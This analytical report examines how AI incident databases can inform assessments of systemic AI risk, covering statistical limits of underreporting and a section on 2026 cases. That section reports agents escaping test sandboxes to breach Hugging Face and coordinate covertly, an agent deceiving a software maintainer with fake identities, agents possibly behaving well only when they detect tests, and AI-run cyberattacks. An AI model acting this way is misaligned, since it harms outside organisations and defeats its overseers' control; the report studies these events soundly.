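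- AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits about such systems
- OpenAI's figures on notices received, content moderation and reports to a US child protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to the same centre

A second index combines several measures of usage, including user numbers, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on models, which has double weight. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value, while the usage index rose to 19 times its starting value. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

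Trout and colleagues discuss the likely direction of each series' bias and test whether the result depends on any one series, but they do not correct the series for bias. In the AIID, public attention grows with usage and brings in more reports, but incidents also become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that the resulting growth in underreporting is much the stronger of the two effects. The companies' figures rise when the companies get better at detecting misuse, and they include harms that were prevented. The number of lawsuits partly reflects lawyers' interest in AI.

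For the test, they recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time. The ratio fell in 44 of these versions. In the other one, the incident index contained only the two companies' figures, which have little data for 2023.

Leaving out series shows that the fall does not depend on a single one, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. If incidents are becoming less likely to enter the AIID, as Trout and colleagues suspect, the AIID series makes the improvement look larger than it is. For reporting alone to explain the 80% fall, the chance that an incident shows up in the index would have had to drop to a fifth of its earlier level in two years. That seems unlikely, though a smaller drop could explain part of the fall.

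A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden some of the improvement. But this comparison also measures usage differently, by the number of messages, which can grow much more slowly than business spending or the volume of text.

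Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional and the incident index as a weak measure, because it mixes actual harm, thwarted misuse and legal claims. The ratio also weights every incident equally, though they argue that the largest losses from a single incident appear to be growing. The rate of ordinary incidents could fall even as the risk of very large ones, which matter most for systemic risk, rises.

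### Estimating missing incidents from overlap

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases two incomplete lists have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

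N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two incident lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and have m in common, the second contains m/n₁ of the cases on the first. If it also contains that share of the cases missing from the first, it contains the same share of all N cases, so n₂/N = m/n₁. With 200 cases on one list, 300 on the other and 60 on both, the estimated total is 1,000. The lists together contain 440 different cases, so 560 would be missing from both.

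The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues expect the sources of the AIID and AIM to overlap substantially, which would clearly violate this assumption. Suppose 10,000 harms occur and the press covers 500 of them. The AIID independently records 40% of the covered cases and AIM 60%, which gives 200 and 300 cases, with 120 on both lists. The formula then gives 200 × 300 / 120 = 500, which is the correct number of harms in the news but omits the other 9,500.

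The estimate may be wrong even as a count of the cases the press covered. A famous case is likely to enter both databases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If 180 cases were on both lists, the estimate would be 333, fewer than the press had covered. Duplicates in AIM have the opposite effect. If its 300 cases appeared as 900 records and the analyst did not merge them, the estimate would rise from 500 to 1,500.

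Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. In the self-harm study, the AIID had six individual cases for 2025 and AIM had three. The estimated total would be six if all three were also in the AIID, nine if only two were, and 18 if only one was. The method would be more useful with a second list that does not depend on the news, such as hospital or court records, if the analyst could match cases between the lists.

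### How underreporting widens the range

Another approach is to treat the missing incidents as unknown and calculate bounds on how much they could change the result. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds for incomplete data, and Srivastava and Sah propose using them for incident databases. They do not calculate any from actual records, but the principle is easy to apply.

Let ρ be the share of all incidents that go unreported, and p the share of recorded incidents with some feature, such as an intentional cause. The share among unreported incidents, q, could be anything from 0 to 1:

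true share = (1 − ρ) × p + ρ × q

The lowest possible value is therefore (1 − ρ) × p and the highest is (1 − ρ) × p + ρ, so the range is exactly ρ wide. According to MIT's tracker, about half of the AIID's incidents had an intentional cause. The table shows what this would imply about all incidents, and how many incidents there would be for every 100 on record.

| Unreported share | Incidents per 100 recorded | Possible share with an intentional cause |
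|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 45–55% |
| 50% | 200 | 25–75% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5–95% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.5–99.5% |

The larger values are realistic for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. For many AI harms, nobody has even a rough estimate of the unreported share, so an analyst cannot tell which row applies.

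Trends are even harder to establish, because the true share in each year could lie anywhere within a range. Suppose the recorded share of intentional incidents rises from 20% to 30%. If the same proportion of incidents is missing in each year, the ranges show a real increase only if that proportion is below about 9%.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If 90% of incidents are missing but an analyst assumes that they are intentional no more often than the recorded ones, the upper bound on the intentional share falls from 95% to 50%. This assumption is hard to defend because successful scammers have reasons to stay hidden.

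### Stable and unstable biases

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. They add the condition that the measurement method must stay the same. Dividing one year's expected records by another's shows why:

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (r₂/r₁)

Here R is the number of records, E exposure, h harm per unit of exposure and r the reporting probability. If a database contains the same share of incidents in both years, even if that share is only 5%, r₂/r₁ is 1 and the trend in records matches the trend in harm.

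The argument is mathematically sound, but reporting to the news-based databases has not been stable. Atherton told TIME that part of the AIID's growth reflects greater media scrutiny. His searches in south-eastern Europe also made incidents there more likely to be recorded than before. AIM changed its method in November 2024, which may distort comparisons between 2024 and 2025.

Late entries distort counts for the most recent period. Mengesha and colleagues' search software leaves out the last three months for this reason. Three months is probably too short for the AIID, because many of its records arrive much later.

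Incident counts can also misstate a trend when the reporting probability for each type of harm stays constant but the mix of harms changes. Suppose a database records 50% of car crashes and 1% of harmful chatbot conversations. In the first year, 100 crashes and 1,000 harmful conversations produce 60 records. In the second year, 100 crashes and 3,000 harmful conversations produce 80. The number of records rises by only a third, although harmful events almost triple. Totals for "AI incidents" are especially vulnerable to this effect because the mix of AI uses is changing quickly.

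Biases are more likely to cancel out when a comparison covers one narrow type of harm and uses the same reporting rules and search throughout. Comparisons of driverless car crashes come close to meeting these conditions. The self-harm estimate is further from meeting them because ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell during the two years, which increased any error from applying OpenAI's figures to other companies.

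When the change in reporting is unknown, an analyst can still calculate how large it would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the self-harm study, individual cases in both databases tripled, as did the estimated exposure. If reporting had stayed the same, the risk of a recordable case per conversation would not have changed. But lawsuits and press coverage probably made such cases more likely to be recorded in 2025, which would mean the risk per conversation fell. This supports the finding of Mengesha and colleagues without relying on OpenAI's tests of its models, though the support is weak because there are so few cases.

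## What the records hold on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control

The databases cover the four specified risks very unevenly. They have many records of political deception and fraud, and fewer of AI-assisted hacking. Since the summer of 2026, they have also had a growing number of records of AI agents attacking real organisations during tests. Cases involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are much harder to find.

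### The composition of the 2026 batches

The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 records from May to July 2026, which Atherton sorted into ten groups. These groups do not follow the Code's categories, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Group | Records | Closest specified risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Harmful manipulation, if the scale is large |
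| Political and civic influence operations | 25 | Harmful manipulation |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | None |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | None |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | None |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | None |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | Cyber offence and loss of control |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | None in most cases |
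| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | None |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | None |

The three groups closest to a specified risk contain 63 records, or 43% of the batch, but 52 of the 63 concern scams or influence operations. The other 11 concern cyber offence or loss of control.

Several agent cases from late July came too late for this batch, so Atherton held them for the next roundup, which covers August to October and appeared on 6 November. The AIID's newer records on agents include Incident 1629, about an Anthropic cybersecurity test that reached a real company, and a record of a UK government test.

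Everyday harms still made up most of the new records in mid-November. Of the five records at the top of the AI Incident Database's front page, only Incident 1828 concerned agents acting against outsiders. The others were a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon selling a parasite remedy, a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in Japan, the unauthorised use of patient data in New York, and the Taiwanese romance scam.

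### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

None of the 148 titles from May to July mentions a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The closest cases are in the chatbot group. Attackers or suspects reportedly consulted ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils, and an attempted stabbing at a police station in Israel.

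These records show that some people who plan violence ask a chatbot for help. But the records are weak evidence about weapons of mass destruction, because people have long been able to commit shootings and stabbings without AI. The Code is concerned with far more destructive weapons. To learn anything about those from a record, an analyst would need to know what the attacker could not have done without the model.

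A check of titles can miss a weapon that only the description mentions, and three months is a short period for such rare events. The OECD's monitor (AIM) is even harder to search because its labels cover the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but not the type of weapon. Its two September records on the misuse of Anthropic's models mention work on weapons, but these mentions don't show how close anyone came to a usable weapon or whether the model made a difference.

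Both databases are also unlikely to record attempts that fail early. If someone asks a model about a pathogen and then gives up, the only traces are in the provider's logs. The lack of cases is therefore reassuring only if an attempt would probably have become public.

### Harmful manipulation

Fourteen of the 25 records of influence operations come from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press. Only three titles name a general-purpose model. In two of those cases, Grok or Gemini misjudged authentic images connected with the war in Iran. For example, Grok reportedly classified a real video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake. Such errors can mislead many people, but they are not strategic attempts to do so.

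The third is Incident 1580, in which accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. Incident 1590 may also be relevant, although its title names no model. It concerns an AI tool, purportedly backed by Philip Morris, that generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules. If such responses influence officials, the case nearly fits the part of the Code's definition that covers high-stakes decision-makers.

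The severity of these cases is hard to judge because the titles describe what somebody made and posted, not whether it changed anyone's vote. A fake video of two Kosovo politicians walking hand in hand may have persuaded thousands of people or none. To find out, researchers would need audience figures and a way to compare people who saw the video with people who did not.

The damage from scams is easier to measure because victims lose money. A woman in Ontario reportedly lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTuber MrBeast, and a scam using a fake Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cost a senior in the same province nearly $1 million. In India, someone impersonated a company director and obtained transfers of about $1.11 million. The largest sum in the batch is $75 million, taken by scam networks that reportedly used a platform called 007TG.

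A platform that serves whole criminal networks could count as systemic manipulation, but a fraud against one person does not. The scam records are hard for a provider to use because none of the 27 titles names a general-purpose model. Most describe cloned voices and faces, which criminals can produce with specialised tools. The records therefore support listing large-scale fraud as a harm to investigate, but provide little evidence of what frontier models contribute to it.

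The chatbot group contains stronger evidence of influence over individuals, including two cases of users who reportedly became more delusional before a homicide or a suicide attempt. In these cases the model is known and the harm was severe, but each involves a single user and no evident strategy. They therefore fit the Code's broader category of risks to public health better than its definition of harmful manipulation.

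### Cyber offence

The 11 records in the group for agents and cybersecurity contain four different kinds of event:

- In three, criminals reportedly used AI to attack others. They built phishing sites with Google's Gemini, extorted money after breaking into a cloud account, and damaged a company's database.
- In another three, people exploited or tried to exploit an AI system, such as a customer-support bot that enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts.
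- Four concern AI agents that caused or risked harm without an attacker, including the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails.
- One concerns an AI-assisted security report that allegedly led to the blocking of a legitimate company's websites.

Only the first kind clearly belongs under cyber offence, although some of the agents did break into other organisations' systems. Counting all 11 as cyberattacks would overstate the number almost fourfold.

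Sysdig, the security firm that discovered and first disclosed the database attack (Incident 1578), described it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. Ransomware attackers make a victim's data unusable and demand payment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1578* (2026), the attacker, whom Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, entered through a vulnerable installation of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and reportedly left the victim's systems unrecoverable.

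The damage was serious for the victim, but one damaged database is far from a large-scale attack on infrastructure. The sources also disagree about how independently the software acted. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the AIM record, describes an attack "without human intervention", while ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that the operation still needed a human in the loop. The AIID record is more cautious and attributes the main claims to Sysdig.

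Neither database identifies the model behind JADEPUFFER, so an analyst cannot tell whether the attack required a frontier model or whether an older, freely available one would have been enough. The flaw was already known, so the case is not evidence that AI found a new way in. The model may have contributed by carrying out many steps quickly and adapting when something failed, which would matter a great deal if it let unskilled criminals attack thousands of victims. The date of the attack is also uncertain. Both records use 1 July, the day Sysdig published its findings, so the attack must have happened earlier.

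In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

Because Anthropic had the logs, it could say which model was involved, how the work was divided and where the model failed. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, which the attackers had to check. The attackers relied mainly on existing hacking tools, so the model contributed speed and labour more than new methods. The case is much better evidence for a scenario than the JADEPUFFER case, even though the figures for how the work was divided come from Anthropic alone. It is less useful for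 estimating how common such campaigns are, since another provider might not have noticed or disclosed one.

### Loss of control: the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented loss-of-control case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models with reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

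METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another research group, and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood Research cautions that OpenAI was still conducting its own inquiry and that its understanding of the incident kept changing.

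Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The AIID's editors reacted quickly, creating the record on 22 July according to the database's Japanese edition. The incident date of 11 July is inferred from Hugging Face's statement about the preceding weekend, according to *Incident 1604* (AI Incident Database, 2026). The record later grew to 12 reports, including statements from both companies but not METR's investigation. A provider that relied on this record alone would miss the most detailed independent account of how the agents cooperated.

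AIM has separate records for the same attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July and labelled "AI incident". Its summary describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The software-generated explanation for the label classes Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, which is debatable for a platform for sharing AI models. This could matter because disrupting critical infrastructure can be a serious incident under the AI Act.

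OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, adds that the agents breached four other platforms. Its explanation identifies the AI system as ChatGPT, although OpenAI was testing models internally and reported no effect on its products' functions. An analyst searching AIM for ChatGPT failures could therefore wrongly attribute this attack to ChatGPT.

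Incident 1604 also offers some evidence that new capabilities contributed to the escape. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The inference assumes that the conditions were otherwise similar. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires this kind of link to a model's capabilities, and records of deepfakes and scams rarely provide it.

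### The UK institute's test

From 25 to 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on two cybersecurity challenges. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. IST gives the total as 17, 15 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. The event fits the AIID's rule for near harm well because a person outside the system prevented the damage. It is less clear whether it would be a near miss under the Code, since that depends on how many users would have installed the malicious code and what it would have done to them.

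The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. UK AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of these choices.

AISI was the first to disclose the incident, on 4 August. The AIID record of it has four reports and a title that describes "unsanctioned actions on the live internet".

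In the passages Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A provider therefore cannot tell from the report whether the agent was willing to deceive a real maintainer or thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. For a provider using the record, the case is mainly evidence about an older model if training solved the problem, but if newer models behave well because they recognise tests, the danger in ordinary use may be as large as before.

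### Agents that took real companies for part of an exercise

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found six in which Claude had reached the live internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

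The testing firm Irregular built the environment. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that in one evaluation, the firm's engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

In two of these cases, the models reached opposite conclusions about whether they were acting on real systems. According to IST, a Mythos 5 agent reasoned that its plan would be an actual attack on the real internet and "not okay", then concluded that the environment was staged and continued. A software package it had published ran on 15 real systems. According to the AI Incident Database, an internal research model in Incident 1629 scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application, but stopped after recognising that the system was real. An analyst could seldom distinguish these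 two kinds of failure from newspaper reports alone.

Anthropic's search is also unusual because it reports the total number of runs searched. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI recorded 19 actions in 122 attempts, but the two figures are not comparable because AISI counted actions, not runs, and used difficult challenges with internet access switched on, while most of Anthropic's runs may have had no route to the internet. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers.

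### The Epoch AI case

Incident 1828 covers three events in late October 2026, in which agents under evaluation by Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), the first disclosure, reports that the agents accessed no private data. The AIID's copy of this report is dated 15 November, so the database added the case within days.

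According to Trajectory Labs, the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI did not name them because it had not verified which models were involved. This is fair to the developers, but it again leaves them with an incident that may or may not concern their own product. The case adds to what the July incidents show because it involved models that anyone can use.

### Who discovered the incidents

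The July disclosures led companies, journalists and outside researchers to look for similar cases. The table gives the first public disclosure of several of them. Most of the dates come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay, 2026).

| Event | When it happened | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in a test | May | 18 September, by Google after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal |
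| Agents try to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | Late September, by the research lab Transluce |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Claude submits a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October, by Anthropic |
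| Agents take unsanctioned actions in the UK test | 25–28 July | 4 August, by AISI |

The delays range from a few days to about four months. The Australian case became public after 14 weeks and the Philadelphia case after 12. Hugging Face and AISI were much faster, probably because Hugging Face had its own AI-based defences and AISI was running the test itself. A small company without such defences might never have noticed the incident.

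Some cases became known only because agents had left traces on other people's servers. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used data from a Portuguese web archive and a service that scans websites. They found two basic hacking attempts, both unsuccessful, and aggressive probing of many other government sites, but no access to non-public information. They did not confidently attribute the attempts on Canadian sites to OpenAI, though the methods resembled those of its agents.

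In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" AI behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company added four in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but had taken months to discover them.

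These searches explain much of the sudden growth in agent records, which still lack the incidents that nobody has looked for. Several of the events date from May and June, before the Hugging Face attack drew wide attention to the subject, so a chart by date of disclosure would show the surge starting too late.

### The Level 2 rating

On 6 August, IST rated three of the summer's cases at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control: the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and the UK test. The scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep AI under control.

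For Level 2, IST requires that the behaviour move from the test environment into real systems and that several observations point to the same warning sign. In these cases, that sign was the unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as accounts or access to other organisations' servers. IST considered the UK test the most worrying because the agent combined hacking with deceiving a person.

The rating reflects both the novelty of the events and their limits. According to IST, the agents seemed to be trying to complete a narrow task rather than pursue a broader goal. In all three cases, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a way to reach the internet. A provider can change each of these conditions.

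Level 2 is one organisation's judgment, made before METR's findings and most of the autumn disclosures. IST also counts the behaviour as having appeared in deployment, although each case began in a test. Someone who gives more weight to the test conditions could reasonably choose a lower level. The later discovery that hundreds of agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack supports a higher one.

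### Whether test events belong in an incident database

Much of the criticism concerns how to interpret the events. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures important issues. Ortutay cites other, unnamed critics who blame security lapses at the companies. Linford (2026), in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*, describes a forensic reconstruction that traced one escape to a misconfigured server. Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt.

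The evidence counts against the suspicion of a stunt. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked, and the Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The point about security lapses is much stronger, because better isolation would probably have prevented most of these incidents, whatever the models tended to do.

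That is a reason to record the security failures, but it doesn't justify leaving out the incidents. The AIID's general rule is sensible here. A test normally remains an issue, but it can become an incident once it affects outsiders. Hugging Face did not consent to an attack, and the maintainer in the UK test had no part in the evaluation. AIM seems to use a looser standard. In September the OECD's list included a record about agents that developed opaque communication in simulated environments, where there may have been no outside victim.

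The objection is stronger when analysts count incidents. The number of test incidents depends on how many tests companies run, how many safeguards they switch off and how thoroughly they read the logs. A company that searches 141,000 runs will look worse than one that searches none. Test incidents therefore need their own label, with a record of which safeguards were on and whether the model was connected to the internet, so that analysts can exclude them from estimates about ordinary use. Atherton's group for agents includes "evaluation contexts" but doesn't separate them from crimes and accidents.

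### Whether loss of control is still nearly absent

The AIID has at least seven records from 2026 in which agents acted outside their users' or developers' intentions, so loss of control is no longer nearly absent from the databases. The records cover the deleted emails, the Hugging Face attack, the UK test, Incident 1629, the Epoch AI case, a Claude model that posted details of a sandbox escape on public websites, and OpenAI agents that posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances.

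At least five of the seven cases happened during tests, so the records still contain little about agents in ordinary use. None of the cases whose details are public shows the most severe form of the risk, in which people know what a model is doing and cannot stop it. Yue could end the program on her computer, and Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the July attack once they had discovered it.

OpenAI was slow to detect the incidents. It noticed the activity on its own systems six days after the break-in had ended, and it took months to find some of the other incidents. A company cannot direct agents whose activity it has not noticed, so the summer's cases arguably met part of the Code's definition of loss of control while they went undetected.

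## What the absence of a recorded catastrophe proves

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM) hold thousands of records, but no known record describes a pandemic started with AI's help, a nationwide blackout after an AI-assisted attack, or a model that permanently escaped human control. This is some evidence that such risks are low, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because people have used today's kind of AI for only a few years and the models keep changing.

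### Missing catastrophes and missing warnings

An attack that killed thousands of people would make international news, so if the databases contain no such attack involving AI, almost certainly none has happened. The main exception is a catastrophe in which nobody recognised AI's role. If a terrorist group released a virus after months of help from a chatbot, newspapers would cover the outbreak, but investigators might never find the chat logs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds that even after a known incident, it can be unclear whether to attribute the harm to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

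Smaller events that might warn of a catastrophe are much easier to miss, because many leave traces only in a company's logs. Openly available models may not leave even those. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes such models as hard to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight. A lack of recorded warnings may therefore only reflect poor reporting.

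Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, burglary is at least rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of residents, with no answer from the rest, is much less reassuring. The incident databases would capture nearly all catastrophes but probably few warnings, so the absence of a recorded catastrophe is stronger evidence than the absence of recorded warnings would be.

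### What four years without a catastrophe rule out

Even with perfect detection, the period of observation is short. General-purpose models reached a mass audience with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, p, has been the same in each year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, a statistician sets this chance to 5%:

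(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years without a recorded catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is 53%. If the risk were 53% every year, four years would still pass without a catastrophe about one time in 20. The bound shows how little the record can exclude without other evidence, and it is not an estimate of the actual risk. The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula partly because it also works for other confidence levels. At 50% confidence, the bound is 16%.

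3/n is a good approximation when n is large, but it is much too high for only four years. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Years without an event | Exact upper bound on annual probability | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
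| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1% a year, and many people would consider even 1% far too high.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers it to frequencies calculated from voluntary reports from doctors and patients, though the bound can overstate how common a side effect is. Incident databases also depend on what people choose to report, so the guidance is a useful precedent for not turning incident counts directly into probabilities.

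Imperfect detection loosens the bound further. If each catastrophe has only a chance d of being recorded as an AI incident, the 53% bound must be divided by d. At d = 0.5 the result is above 100%, so four years without a recorded catastrophe rule out no probability, however high, at this level of confidence.

Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people had 4 billion conversations with chatbots, spread evenly over four years, and none led to a catastrophe. The upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe per conversation is then about 3 in 4 billion. At that rate, another billion conversations next year would cause 0.75 catastrophes on average, so there could be up to a 53% chance of at least one, the same as when counting years. If people had 4 billion conversations next year instead, the bound would be 95%.

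### Changing models and changing risk

These calculations assume that the risk per year or per use is constant, which is hard to defend for AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past an obstacle where earlier OpenAI models had given up. A long period without an escape by the earlier models would have been a poor guide to what the newer ones could do. A related problem is that if countries limited AI development and no serious incident followed, this would be weak evidence that development without the limits would be safe. Finke considers this the most important weakness of using incident records in a treaty.

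*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the risk of losing control of AI with a hazard rate, which is the probability of the catastrophe in a given month if it has not already happened. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards over a period, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

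In this model, the hazard rises with capability because a more capable AI is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape. Safety research lowers the hazard, and lessons learned now also lower it for later models. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, so it is unclear whether the hazard is rising or falling overall.

How much the record limits future risk depends heavily on whether the hazard is rising or falling. Four years without a recorded catastrophe limit the cumulative hazard for those years to about 3, at 95% confidence. The table shows the highest probability of a catastrophe in the fifth year that this limit allows under three assumptions about the trend.

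| Yearly hazard | Upper bound for the fifth year |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 10% |
| Stays the same | 53% |
| Doubles every year | 96% |

All three rows use the same record, which contains no catastrophe. Anyone who concludes from it that next year looks safe is relying mostly on an assumption about the trend, and that assumption has to be based on tests of the models and their safeguards.

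### When one event outweighs the rest

Risk also depends on severity, and past averages can be very misleading if a few rare events cause most of the harm. Srivastava and Sah estimate expected loss by multiplying the probability of harm by its average severity. Their main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. Suppose such a firm had previously had 1,000 software failures costing $10,000 each. A single $440 million loss would raise the average from $10,000 to about $450,000 and account for 98% of all losses.

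The same arithmetic applies to deaths. If ordinary AI accidents killed 100 people a year, and each year there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed a million, the expected number of deaths would be 1,100 a year, with 1,000 of those coming from the catastrophe. Yet there would be a 99.6% chance that a four-year record contained only the ordinary accidents. An analyst who averaged that record would estimate 100 deaths a year and miss about nine-tenths of the expected harm.

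Nobody knows whether AI carries a small chance of a huge catastrophe. Incident records can't settle the question quickly, because they would probably look the same for many years whether or not that risk existed.

### Updating on an empty record

The 95% bound ignores whatever an analyst already believes for other reasons. Bayes' theorem takes prior beliefs into account and shows how much a clean record should change them. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under the high-risk hypothesis, a catastrophe had probability h of happening during the period, and under the low-risk hypothesis it had probability l. If it had happened, the chance of its being detected and recorded would have been d. The chance of an empty record is then 1 − hd under high risk and 1 − ld under low risk, so an empty record multiplies the odds of high against low risk by

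(1 − hd) / (1 − ld)

With h = 0.3 and l = 0.01, the factor is 0.71 if detection is certain. An analyst who at first considered the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of high risk from 50% to 41%. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the factor is 0.94 and the probability falls only to about 49%.

The change is even smaller when both probabilities are low. For h = 1% and l = 0.01%, the factor is 0.99 with perfect detection, although h is a hundred times as high as l. Serious disagreements about AI catastrophe often cover ranges like this. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared AI with groups of past events and found that they supported starting estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by AI before 2070. Four years without a recorded catastrophe will not bring people at opposite ends of that range much closer together.

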